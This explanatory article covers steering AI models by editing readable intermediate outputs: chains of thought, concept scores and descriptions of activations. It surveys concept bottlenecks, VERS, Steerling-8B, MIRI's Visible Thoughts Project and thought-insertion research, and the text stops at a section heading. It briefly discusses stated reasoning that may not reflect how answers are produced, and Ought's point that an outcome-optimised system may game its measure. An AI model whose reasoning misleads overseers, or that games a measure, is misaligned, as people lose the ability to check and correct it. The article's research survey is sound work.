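# Steering AI models through readable reasoning, and matching models to human mental models

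## What does it mean to steer a model through its reasoning?

Steering a model through its reasoning means changing what an AI model does by changing something readable that it produced on the way to its answer. Most of the research concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It adds that piece to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text until the reply is complete. Each new piece therefore depends on what the model has already written, so an edit halfway through a reply can in principle change how the reply ends.

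A language model's chain of thought is the step-by-step text it writes before its answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought every time. However, Vitenko (2026) notes in *VERS*, a paper on shortening these chains, that many of the checks in them don't change the final answer.

Chains of thought are one kind of intermediate output, which is anything readable that a model produces on the way to its answer. Another kind is the concept score, a number the model gives to a named concept, such as 0.9 for "has a red beak" when identifying a bird. Concept bottleneck models compute their answers from these scores alone. A third kind is the plan, a list of steps that a system will carry out next. An intervention is any change that someone makes to an intermediate output from outside the model, and a correction is an intervention that a person makes to fix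 an error.

Annotators are people whom developers pay or ask to label, rate or correct the data used to train or test a model. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. For example, someone who presses a lift button repeatedly to make the lift come faster is using a mental model of the lift that is probably wrong.

### A parcel that takes five days

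Suppose a user tells a language model that a parcel leaves on the 10th and asks when it will arrive. The user does not give a delivery time, so the model assumes one. It writes "the parcel leaves on the 10th, delivery takes 5 days" and answers "the 15th". But the user has paid for faster delivery, so they change the 5 to a 3 and have the model rewrite its answer from that point.

If the edit changes the answer to the 13th, the user has steered the model. If the answer stays the 15th, it did not depend on the sentence about delivery, or at least not on that sentence alone.

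The answer might also become the 12th. The edit then had an effect, but it is hard to say what, because no single way of counting gives both the old answer and the new one. If the model counted the day of posting as day one, a three-day parcel posted on the 10th would arrive on the 12th, but a five-day parcel would arrive on the 14th, and the model had said the 15th. This may be the worst of the three results for the user, who could easily think the correction had worked. An unchanged answer would at least show that it had failed.

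### Other ways to change the answer

Steering a model through its reasoning is a small part of the wider field of model steering. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software toolkit from IBM, sorts steering methods by where they act: the input, the model's weights or architecture, its internal state while it runs, and the process that produces the output.

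Prompting changes the model's input. For example, the user could have written "I paid for three-day delivery" in the question. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the numbers that are fixed by training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. A developer could train the model further on examples in which parcels take three days, but that would also change the answer for every later user, including those whose parcels take five days.

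Activation steering changes a model's internal state through its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a particular text. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) defines the method as adding a learned direction to the activations, without retraining. One common recipe, which Miehling and colleagues include in their toolkit, starts with pairs of replies to the same prompts, where one reply shows some behaviour and the other does not. The researcher averages the difference between their activations, multiplies the result by a chosen strength, and adds it at one layer of the model as the model writes. Somebody could perhaps find a "faster delivery" direction this way. The user could then adjust its strength, but would have no 5 to replace with a 3. It is also easy to set the strength too high. When the IBM group increased the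 strength of a related method, which rescales the model's attention to its instructions, the model followed instructions better up to a point, after which both its instruction-following and the quality of its replies got worse.

These methods overlap. Editing a chain of thought is mechanically close to prompting, because once the user has changed the 5 to a 3, the model receives the edited sentence as text, just as it received the question. But a prompt is the user's statement of the problem, while the chain of thought is supposed to be the model's own working. Editing that working tests whether it affects the answer, which improving the prompt does not do.

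A second border case involves activations that a person can edit in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a pair of models, one to describe an activation in plain text and the other to rebuild an activation from the description. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the descriptions contained the planned rhyme word "rabbit" before the model had written it. According to Vitenko, the researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two activations at that same point.

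In this method, a person edits a readable sentence, and the model receives a vector. A separate model writes the original sentence as a description, which is not a step in producing the answer and can be partly invented. One description that Vitenko prints is correct that the model has run into a contradiction, but then quotes a sentence that appears nowhere in the model's working. The method seems best classed as activation steering in which the person specifies the change in words.

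Vitenko's own method moves further from the text. He edited the descriptions at 35 points in one solved problem, replacing a predicted moment of doubt with a predicted next step, and averaged the resulting vectors into one fixed direction. Adding that direction at paragraph breaks shortened a small model's output by 45.8% on a test of school arithmetic and lowered its accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On competition mathematics, models of every size he tried lost between 3 and 7 points. The direction suppressed checks the model needed along with those it didn't. A person reading the chain of thought could have tried to keep the useful ones.

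### Four conditions

The parcel yields four conditions for steering a model through its reasoning:

1. The intermediate output is readable. The user can find the delivery time and understand what it claims.
2. Changing it changes behaviour. The answer moves away from the 15th.
3. The change is the one that an informed person expects. The answer becomes the 13th and not the 12th.
4. The rest of the behaviour stays put. The reply keeps its language and format, and the model does not also move the posting date or start recommending another courier.

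Steerability through reasoning is the degree to which changing an intermediate output changes the model's behaviour in the way the person intended, and only in that way. It comes in degrees because a model may follow most edits but not all, or follow them only on easy problems.

Readability is the easiest of the four to get and the easiest to overrate. The sentence "Delivery takes 5 days" is clear even if the model would still have answered "the 15th" without it. Tests of faithfulness check whether the answer depends on the sentence. They measure how far stated reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer.

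A model is sometimes right to keep its answer. If the question itself had given a delivery time of five days, a model that went back to the question and kept the 15th would have caught the user's mistake. Whether an unchanged answer is a failure of steering or good error-checking depends on what the person had reason to expect.

The user expects the 13th because, in their mental model, the AI takes the posting date, adds the delivery time and reports the sum. Another user may believe that the AI allows for Sundays, when the courier does not deliver, and will expect the 14th if a Sunday falls in the three days. An answer of the 13th would then match the first user's expectation but not the second's. Judging whether the edit worked as intended therefore requires the person's prediction as well as the model's output. The prediction is preferably written down before the answer appears, because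 almost any answer can be made to look reasonable afterwards.

The word "informed" matters too. It means someone who understands the task, has read the intermediate output and knows what the edit was. If such a person still predicts wrongly, either their picture of the model is mistaken or the model does not work in the way its text suggests. (A match between a model and a person's mental model can mean several different things, and the prediction of a single edit is only one of them.)

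Research on activation steering has a more developed vocabulary for the requirement that steering change only its target. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (2026) separates efficacy, whether the intended property changes, from specificity, whether everything else stays the same. It divides specificity into three parts. First, the model should remain fluent and do well on ordinary benchmarks. Second, it should keep properties closely related to the target, so a model steered away from refusing harmless requests should still refuse dangerous ones. Third, it should keep those related properties when circumstances change, such as during a deliberate attack.

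Ong and colleagues steered three openly available models and measured the effect on 67 behaviours. Side effects were common and often one-way, meaning that steering one behaviour changed another but not the reverse. The researchers could largely predict these effects before steering. They steered with vectors, though, and editing text could turn out better or worse.

### What other authors mean by the word

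The four conditions are a working definition. The field has no settled one, and papers use "steerability" to mean rather different things.

Miehling and colleagues use "steering" for any lightweight, deliberate control of a model's behaviour, which includes everything above. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the word for how well activation steering works, measured by shifts in the scores a model assigns to multiple-choice options. Neither usage requires a readable step between the intervention and the model's behaviour.

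Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, distinguish what a model can produce from what a user with a specific aim can get out of it, and use "steerability" only for the latter. To test it, they sample an output from a model and ask people to reproduce it using the same model. The image and language models they tested did poorly, even though each target had come from the model itself. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) defines a related property, "controllability", more formally. A language model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text leads the model almost surely to that sentence or to another with the same meaning. This definition requires only that a suitable prompt exists, not that a user could find it or understand why it worked.

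*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring whether a model delivers what the user asked for, although it too studies prompts. Chang and colleagues asked language models to rewrite texts and placed each text in a space whose dimensions were reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. In this space, z₀ is the original text, z* is what the user wants and ẑ is what the model produces. The steering error is the distance between z* and ẑ. It has one part along the direction the user asked for, from z₀ to z*, and another at right angles to it. Miscalibration is the first part divided by the size of the requested change. Side effects are measured by the second part divided by the size of the change the model actually made.

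In the parcel example, the user asked for the date to move from the 15th to the 13th, two days earlier. An answer of the 13th has a miscalibration of 0. Staying at the 15th misses by two days out of two, which gives 1, and the 12th overshoots by one day out of two, which gives 0.5. The 12th therefore scores better than no change, and it may be better for a user who only wants to be roughly right. But the score doesn't show whether the written steps govern the answer, because it records only how far off the answer was and not that nobody could have foreseen it.

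Chang and colleagues found that the main problem was side effects. The largest model in their main comparison, from the Llama 3.3 family, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random guessing. Its side-effect score was 0.718, on a scale where 1 means that all the movement was in directions the user had not requested. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but their side effects remained high. The study tested models from 2025 and earlier on a rewriting task, so the numbers may well have improved since. It is still worth distinguishing between making too much or too little of the requested change and changing something else as well.

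### The Visible Thoughts Project

People wanted to read and change a model's thoughts before today's reasoning models existed. In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, announced the Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI hypothesized that training language models to produce visible thoughts could make the models easier to understand, but someone had to write the thoughts before this could be tested.

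MIRI chose text adventures like those in AI Dungeon, a game popular at the time in which a player types an action and a language model, acting as the "dungeon master", describes what happens. The project asked human authors to play the dungeon master and write down their thoughts as they made up the story. Those thoughts had to help construct the next passage, rather than explain it afterwards.

In the sample that MIRI published, a new student at a magical academy hears a shout on the way to breakfast. According to the thoughts, the shout comes from Morven, a fire mage who has just met a zombie. The student's roommate, Lior, recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie, so he will worry about fire. In the story, Lior says he hopes Morven isn't about to set the academy alight. If someone changed Morven from a fire mage to an ice mage in the thoughts, Lior should worry about something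 else. This is like the parcel example with 5 and 3, except that no single answer is correct, so the test has to be whether the new story makes sense given the new thought.

MIRI wanted to verify that "we can get different sensible outputs by intervening on the thoughts". It also wanted an untrained observer to be able to read the thoughts and accurately predict how the story would develop in the short run. These aims are connected because someone who cannot predict the story from the thoughts is unlikely to choose the right thought to change.

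The project was large for its time. A full story would have about 1,000 steps, each with about 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of narration. It would total around 300,000 words and take a skilled author about two months. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories and another $1 million for a batch of a hundred. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, was not optimistic about plans that rely on readable thoughts to make AI safe, but he and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted evidence on how far one could get real systems to work in steps that people can read.

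Some readers raised practical objections. The language models of the day could handle only a couple of thousand word-pieces at a time, so hundreds of short stories looked more useful than a few enormous ones, and the pay per word was low for skilled fiction writers. The more serious objection was that a model trained on such data might predict the thoughts and the story by unrelated means. People might then mistake the thoughts for an account of how the model worked, when they were just more text it had learned to write. Defenders replied that the intervention test would catch this, because thoughts that didn't influence the story would fail it.

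One reader suggested an easy test to run before anyone wrote a novel. It was to train a model on arithmetic problems with machine-generated explanations and see whether it often got the explanation wrong but the answer right. If it did, the model was producing the explanation and the answer by separate processes.

The objection has some force against the design MIRI sketched. One mode of the model would read the story so far and write a thought. A second mode would read both the story and the thought, then write the next passage. The second mode could use the thought, but it could also write the passage from the story alone.

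Nobody ran the experiment as planned. From March 2023 the project paid new authors $10 a step in place of the $20,000 prizes, and in May 2024 it closed. According to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the organisation had hoped to get a new kind of training data and to find a capable person who would build an organisation around producing it, but neither happened. The field had also changed, so a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful more than two years later. The closure is therefore good evidence that it is difficult to get people to write 300,000 words of thoughts, but it provides very little evidence about whether the hypothesis was true.

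### Making the steps do the work

Some readers of MIRI's announcement compared it with the work of Ought, a research organisation that was building Elicit, an AI research assistant. The comparison is useful because Ought wanted the reasoning steps to be a working part of the computation. Ought (2022) places machine learning systems on a spectrum from "outcome-based" to "process-based". Developers optimise outcome-based systems as a whole for the quality of their final results. Ought defines process-based systems as built on task decompositions that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps.

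Its main example is a literature review. Someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them can make the question precise, search for candidate papers, and check whether each paper addresses the question, reports a randomised trial and has an acceptable risk of bias. They then discard the papers that fail and summarise the rest. Each step makes sense on its own, and people can demonstrate it, check it or train a model to do it separately.

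In the parcel example, one component finds the posting date, a second looks up the delivery time, and a third adds the two numbers. If the third component sees only those numbers and can add, changing the 5 to a 3 must change the answer. The design guarantees this, whereas MIRI could only have hoped to find it by testing. But the guarantee depends on keeping the components separate. If the adding component also sees the original question, or if the number it receives somehow carries extra information, it could reach an answer without relying on the step that the user edited.

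Ought gave two reasons for building systems this way. The outcomes of some tasks, such as long-range forecasting, arrive too late to train on, so developers can only judge the process. A system optimised for a measured outcome may also learn to game the measure.

Ought acknowledged in the essay that training all of a system's parts together can almost always improve its performance on a given metric, but that the parts then lose some of their intended meaning. MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess at expert level, has a component whose label suggests a model of how the game changes from move to move. Because its makers trained all the components jointly for reward, that component need not represent the game in a way people can read. Ought also conceded that in vision and language, systems with hand-designed structure had fallen far behind those trained end to end. One reader objected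 that human supervision is scarce and might be more useful for specifying the desired outcome than for maintaining a complicated process.

*Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023), an early experiment, tested a system somewhere between the two designs. Hu and Clune trained an agent to carry out instructions, such as fetching a coloured box, in a simulated grid of rooms. At each step, one part of the agent wrote a short thought, such as "open red door to explore", and another part chose the action. To get thoughts for training, they translated the internal states of a hand-coded solver into English, which gave them a million annotated examples without hiring writers. The part that chose actions received the thought, but it also received the instruction and everything the agent had observed, much as in MIRI's sketch.

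When Hu and Clune replaced the agent's own thoughts with the solver's, the agent succeeded almost every time, even in environments far harder than those it had trained on. They take this as evidence that people can steer such an agent by injecting thoughts, and it does show that the thoughts influenced the actions. But the solver's thoughts were always good plans for the agent's instruction, so the two never conflicted. A harder test would be to inject "open blue door" when the instruction is to open the red one, and see which door the agent opens.

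## Can people steer a model by correcting the concepts it uses?

In a concept bottleneck model, a person can overwrite a concept score and have the model recompute its answer with the new value. The model computes its answer only from the concept scores, whereas Hu and Clune's agent could in principle have acted without using its thoughts.

The idea goes back at least to 2009, when researchers used it to recognise faces and animals. Neural networks that went straight from image to answer soon outperformed those early systems. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea and studied what happens when someone corrects the concepts. One task was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays through ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs through 112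 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape.

### From an X-ray to a grade

The input is x, the true concept values are c and the true answer is y. The first part of the model, g, takes the X-ray and predicts the concepts, ĉ. The second part, f, uses ĉ to compute the predicted answer, ŷ. To train the model, developers need X-rays that people have labelled with both the concepts and the grade. After training, the model predicts the concepts itself.

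Suppose there are only two concepts, each scored from 0 (absent) to 3 (severe), and f is linear, which means that it multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

grade = 0.2 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs

For one patient, the model scores narrowing at 1 and bone spurs at 2, so the grade is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.6. A radiologist sees on the X-ray that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image. She changes the 2 to a 0, and f gives 0.2 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.8. She could have predicted this change from the weights. The narrowing score stays at 1 because f does not reprocess the X-ray. At least in principle, this meets all four conditions for steering a model through its reasoning.

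As with Ought's separate components, the guarantee no longer holds if f also receives the X-ray. Koh and colleagues note that developers may still want to give f the X-ray when their list of concepts is incomplete.

The radiologist's correction changes only a number in the model. If arthritis causes swelling, a model can use swelling to predict arthritis, and correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the prediction. But reducing the patient's swelling would not necessarily treat the arthritis.

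Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the human concept labels, and f learns to predict the answer from those same labels. The two parts meet only after training, when f starts receiving g's predictions.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions. If g tends to overrate bone spurs, f can learn to discount them.
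- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. A small λ lets the model bend the concepts to get better answers.

In sequential training, f learns to discount g's inflated scores. This helps until a radiologist replaces a score with the true value, because f discounts that too. In independent training, f learns from true values, so it suits a radiologist who corrects everything but does a little worse than sequential training when nobody corrects anything.

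### What correct corrections achieved in 2020

Without any corrections, the bottleneck was at least as accurate as an ordinary network on the knee X-rays. Its typical error (root-mean-square error, on a scale of grades from 0 to 3) was between 0.42 and 0.44 for all three kinds of training, against 0.44 for the ordinary network. On the birds, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of photographs, the jointly trained bottleneck 19.9%, and the other two versions about 24%.

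Koh and colleagues then replaced predicted concepts with true ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, as one would expect. The bird models also improved substantially, but only after several groups of concepts were corrected.

The corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from radiologists or birdwatchers, so they simulated an expert who is never wrong. The bird test was especially favorable to the method because the researchers had used majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept labels. They thought a single radiologist working with the knee model might outperform either one alone, but said showing this would need more careful studies with people.

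Corrections worked less well in two of their other experiments. When they trained the knee model jointly with λ at only 0.01, entering the true concepts made its answers slightly worse. When they replaced the small three-layer network that served as f with a linear layer like the one in the example above, the model was about as accurate before corrections, but corrections helped less. They could not explain why. A linear layer makes the effect of a correction easy to predict, but that evidently does not make the correction more useful.

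In the sequential and joint bird models, f received raw scores with no fixed maximum, so a person who wanted to mark the wing as black had no obvious number to enter. The researchers used a value near the top of the range seen in training. When f received probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, corrections worked better, but the joint model's error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

### Measuring intervenability

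Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the usefulness of corrections into a formal measure, which they call intervenability. In the notation used here, it is

intervenability = E [ L(f(ĉ), y) − L(f(c′), y) ]

L is the loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. The first term is the loss when the model uses its own concept scores, and the second is the loss after someone replaces them with edited scores c′. E is the average over cases (x, c, y) drawn from a population D and over edits drawn from a distribution π, which describes which concepts people change and what values they enter. The evaluation by Koh and colleagues uses one choice of π, in which every edit sets some concepts to their true values.

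If the patient's true grade is 1 and L is the squared error, the loss in the example was (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36 before the correction and (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 after it, so this case contributes 0.32 to the average. If the radiologist had mistakenly raised the bone spurs to 3, the predicted grade would have become 2.0, the loss 1, and the contribution −0.64.

The measure therefore depends on who makes the corrections. The same model can score high when a perfect expert corrects it and much lower when a tired one does. A model that is already accurate will also score low, because there is little error left to remove. The measure rises whenever answers get closer to the truth, whether or not the person expected them. A different f might have moved the grade to exactly 1.0 and scored 0.36, even if the radiologist had no idea why.

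Laguna and colleagues also wanted to correct concepts in ordinary networks, which have no concept scores to overwrite. They first train a probe, a small model that predicts the concepts from the network's activations. When a doctor corrects a concept's value, the method searches for activations close to the original ones that make the probe predict the corrected value. The network then finishes its computation using the new activations. Like editing the text descriptions of activations, this lets a person steer the activations in readable terms.

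On chest X-rays, these edits did not improve an ordinary network's answers. Laguna and colleagues suggest that its predictions relied less on the chosen concepts. A probe can find information that the rest of the network does not use, which may be why the edits had no benefit. They then fine-tuned the network to answer well after correct edits, which made corrections more effective than in a concept bottleneck model. Even when nobody intervened, fine-tuning raised the network's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) from 0.789 to 0.808, compared with 0.765 for the bottleneck model.

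The chest X-ray task was an easy test of corrections, though. The network had to predict whether an X-ray showed any finding at all, and the concepts were the individual findings, so a doctor who marks a fracture as present has almost given it the answer.

### Related concepts and remembered corrections

Correcting concepts one at a time is slow, but one correction often provides information about other concepts. Koh and colleagues used the simplest version of this idea in their bird experiments. One answer about wing colour set all the wing-colour concepts at once, so a person who said "red" did not also have to say "not black".

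Concept realignment extends this to concepts that merely tend to occur together. Suppose the model scores a knee at 0 for both narrowing and bone spurs, and the radiologist corrects the narrowing to 3. The grade rises from 0.2 to 2.0. If most knees with such severe narrowing in the training data had bone spurs at 2, the bone spur score of 0 looks doubtful. A realignment step would raise that score to 2, which would raise the grade to 2.8.

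If the patient does have bone spurs, this saves the radiologist a correction. If not, her correction to one concept has made another wrong. Whether that counts as a side effect depends on what she expected, so the interface should at least show her which scores changed and let her correct them in place.

In tests on animal photographs, Laguna and colleagues found that accuracy rose faster when they corrected the most uncertain concepts first than when they chose concepts at random.

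A correction is normally lost once the case is closed. A system could instead store it with the model's internal representation of the X-ray and apply it again when a new X-ray has a similar representation. The radiologist would not have to dismiss the same image flaw repeatedly, but the system would also reuse her mistakes. If she wrongly dismissed a real bone spur and 40 later X-rays matched the stored case, up to 40 patients could receive a grade that is 0.8 too low. People do make this kind of error when they label and correct. Linking each reused correction to its original case would let people find and fix the affected grades.

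### When a concept does not mean what its name says

All of this assumes that the "bone spurs" score measures only bone spurs. Leakage occurs when a score carries information beyond its name. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. Changing such a score still has exactly the effect on the output that the model's arithmetic implies, but the name describes only part of what the user is changing.

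Suppose older patients in the training data tend to have worse arthritis, and the model has no concept for age. Joint training could produce bone-spur scores of 2.3 for older patients and 1.7 for younger ones when the correct value for both is 2. Both scores round to 2, so they look correct. When the radiologist enters 2 for an older patient, thinking she is confirming the score, she removes the information about age, and the grade falls by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

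Leakage is a plausible explanation for why true values can make answers worse. Laguna and colleagues found that corrections hurt a bottleneck they had added to an already trained network, using an artificial dataset whose concepts left out some of what determined the answer. They suggest leakage as a possible cause. Independent training offers some protection because f learns only from human labels, so it cannot learn to use a hidden code in the scores. However, it had an error of 24.0% on the bird task, instead of 19.9%.

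Identifiability is a separate problem from leakage, and arises when several ways of assigning names to scores fit the data equally well. In the knee formula, if nobody had labelled the concepts, swapping the names "narrowing" and "bone spurs" would not change any grade. Labels rule out that swap only if the two concepts differ in some of the labelled examples.

The bird labels show how this can fail. Because all birds of a species shared the same labels, a model could learn a concept only from differences between species. If every species with black wings also had a black tail, a detector of black tails would score perfectly as a detector of black wings. Testing the model on a species with black wings and a white tail would reveal the mistake, but testing it on more photographs of the same species would not.

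Image backgrounds can cause similar trouble. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The bottleneck models misidentified about 48% to 50% of the birds, compared with 63% for the ordinary network. They did better because each concept had appeared against many backgrounds. But their concept scores were wrong about 7% of the time, up from about 3% on the original photographs, probably because some of the scores depended a little on the background.

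One remedy is to ground each concept in prototypes, which are example parts of images that a person can look at. If the prototypes for "black wings" all show tails, the person can replace them before correcting any scores. This makes a concept's meaning easier to check, but someone still has to judge whether the score depends on the wing or the feathers, because a picture of a black wing shows both.

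### Language models with built-in concepts

Ten concepts may be enough to grade a knee, but a language model needs many more because it writes about so many subjects. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with more than 33,000 named concepts. It has 8 billion parameters and works by diffusion, filling in masked positions in a block of text instead of always adding the next piece.

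There was too much text to label by hand, so the researchers used language models to tag millions of documents, merged the tags into a library of concepts, and trained a smaller model to label more than a trillion word-pieces. To check the concepts, they showed nine annotators only the words most characteristic of each of 100 concepts. The annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. In a second round on 34 concepts, annotators rated the fit of the machine-written names at 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. These results are encouraging about the names, but they show how well the names fit the training text, not how well they describe what the finished model does with each concept.

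Just before Steerling-8B chooses its words, a concept module splits its internal state h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is a sum of directions for the named concepts, each multiplied by its concept's score. û is the same kind of sum for the unnamed concepts the model learned during training, of which there are about three times as many. ε is the remainder. Because the last step is linear, each candidate word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

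This bottleneck is much looser than the one in the knee model, where the answer came from named concepts alone. After further training, the concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, but that figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of the output depends on concepts a person can read. The researchers kept ε because the model was noticeably less capable without it, although removing it would have raised the figure to 100% by construction.

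They took several steps against leakage. Early in training, they gave the rest of the model the labelled concepts instead of the predicted ones, then gradually phased this out because labels are not available when the model is in use. They also penalised linear dependence between the named and unnamed parts. This helps keep the two from duplicating each other, but it would not detect a "sports" score that also encodes gender.

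Adding concepts moderately reduced the model's ability. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. In smaller models, the researchers found that adding concepts reduced performance by roughly the same amount as scale increased.

The researchers steer Steerling-8B by adding a concept's direction to the model's internal state at every masked position, across many layers, before the concept module computes its scores. This is not quite the same as overwriting a score, because the change can also affect the scores of other concepts.

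The researchers tested this on 72 concepts. A language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept was present and one for quality. The researchers combined the two averages with a harmonic mean, which is low if either average is low.

| Steerling-8B | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| First version, concept named in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
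| First version, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

In the first version, steering put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but it made the writing worse. About a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, never became active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of such interventions in the model's training. They then trained it on examples with added concept directions, rewarding it for activating the concept and for using words typical of it. The combined score rose to 1.148, about the same as a simple prompt had scored on the earlier version. Building a concept into a model is evidently not enough to make the model respond well when that concept is changed.

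The success score measures only the target concept and the quality of the text, so a story steered towards sports could also become more male or more informal without losing a point. The researchers found one such side effect while developing their method for suppressing concepts. When they subtracted the direction for "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because those words pointed the opposite way. They changed the method so that it suppresses only the words that point towards the concept. This fixes that side effect, but finding others would require scoring many concepts that nobody meant to change, much as Ong and colleagues did for 67 behaviours.

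### Steering by editing a description

Vitenko's VERS lets a person use a sentence to specify a change, rather than choose from a fixed list of concepts. It edits text descriptions of a model's activations, not the chain of thought itself, and turns the edits into one direction that shortens reasoning. His more detailed tests show how much the effect depends on the wording.

Vitenko first made single edits at a low strength. Where the model was about to continue normally, editing the description to predict a double-check raised the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%. Where it was about to write "Wait", editing the description to predict an ordinary next step lowered the rate of doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%. Random changes of the same size had much less effect, so the model was responding to something about the content of the edit.

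The averaged directions were less predictable. The direction for continuing worked, but the one built from the double-check edit did not reliably add doubt. To get more doubt, Vitenko had to reverse the direction for continuing, which almost doubled the number of doubtful paragraphs at low strength. The two edits read as opposites, but the resulting directions were almost unrelated. Five paraphrases of the successful edit also gave noticeably different directions. Vitenko did not test whether generic sentences, written without any description of the model's activations, would have worked as well.

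Simply asking the model to solve problems concisely was a strong alternative to VERS. On the full test of school arithmetic, this instruction cut the model's output by 34.9% with almost no change in accuracy. VERS cut it by about 11 percentage points more but slightly reduced accuracy. On the 322 questions from earlier experiments, which were harder for the model, the instruction raised accuracy by 2.64 points, while VERS left it roughly unchanged.

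The losses were largest on 128 competition problems, where VERS also saved less:

| Size of model (parameters) | Accuracy without VERS | Change with VERS | Output saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.0% | −7.0 points | 14.1% |
| 8 billion | 72.7% | −3.2 points | 11.1% |
| 30 billion | 76.6% | −5.4 points | 11.6% |
| 235 billion | 83.4% | −5.6 points | 22.5% |

An obvious way to improve the steering is to leave the useful checks alone. In a sample of 1,000 solutions, only 1.8% of the episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 41% left a right answer unchanged. Vitenko trained a probe that could predict fairly well when a useful check was about to start, and switched off the steering at those points. This saved less output than switching it off at the same share of points chosen at random, and preserved no more accuracy. He also built a direction from the unneeded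 checks alone, but it was almost identical to the original. The model's activations contained some information about which checks mattered, but neither method used it successfully.

VERS has a similar problem with success scores. Vitenko counted doubt by looking for English words and phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me verify". At full strength on the competition problems, the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts, and the count would not have included any doubts it expressed in Chinese.

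## Can inserted text redirect a chain of thought?

Vitenko edited descriptions of a model's activations, but a person can also write directly into the chain of thought. This can work because the model predicts each new word-piece from the question and all the reasoning so far, whoever wrote it. An inserted sentence can therefore change the reasoning that follows and also influence the answer directly.

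The effect may still be small. The inserted sentence could be one among hundreds, and the model may contradict it a few lines later, just as it often withdraws claims of its own. (How well models recover from disturbed reasoning is a question about whether the reasoning determines the answer at all.)

### Thinking Intervention

Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, describe this kind of steering with a function that checks the unfinished reasoning each time the model is about to write another piece:

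intervene(x, r) = "no change" or r̃

Here x is the question and r is the reasoning so far. If the result is "no change", the model writes its next piece as usual. Otherwise the new text r̃ replaces all of r, and the model continues from there. Since r̃ can be any text, the definition covers adding a sentence, deleting one, and changing a delivery time from 5 to 3.

It is hard to decide in general when to intervene, because the function only has an incomplete chain of thought to go on. Wu and colleagues mostly use a simpler version with a set of trigger strings, S, and a prepared sentence, v:

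intervene(x, r) = r followed by v, if r ends with a string in S; otherwise "no change"

The choice of trigger determines where the sentence goes:

- At the start, the trigger is the marker that opens the model's reasoning.
- At a transition, it is a word such as "wait" or "Hmm", which often comes before the model reviews its work.
- At the end, it is the marker that closes the reasoning, so the sentence arrives just before the answer.

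Suppose a user writes, "I would like to write an itinerary without using any commas." A reasoning model might plan the trip at length, lose track of the request and write "museum, lunch, river walk". To prevent this, a program inserts "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas" right after the marker that opens the reasoning. The model continues from that sentence, perhaps deciding to put each activity on its own line.

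Wu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, restate the constraints in each request as a reminder, such as "Ensure the answer does not use any commas." They then put "I should" in front of it to form the inserted sentence. This sentence contains no new information, because the user has already asked for no commas. Researchers can compare what happens when the reminder is in the prompt, in the reasoning, in both or in neither.

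Inserting the sentence at the start of the chain also differs from correcting a delivery time, because the model has not yet written any reasoning to correct. The sentence can only influence the reasoning that follows.

### Insertion compared with a reminder in the prompt

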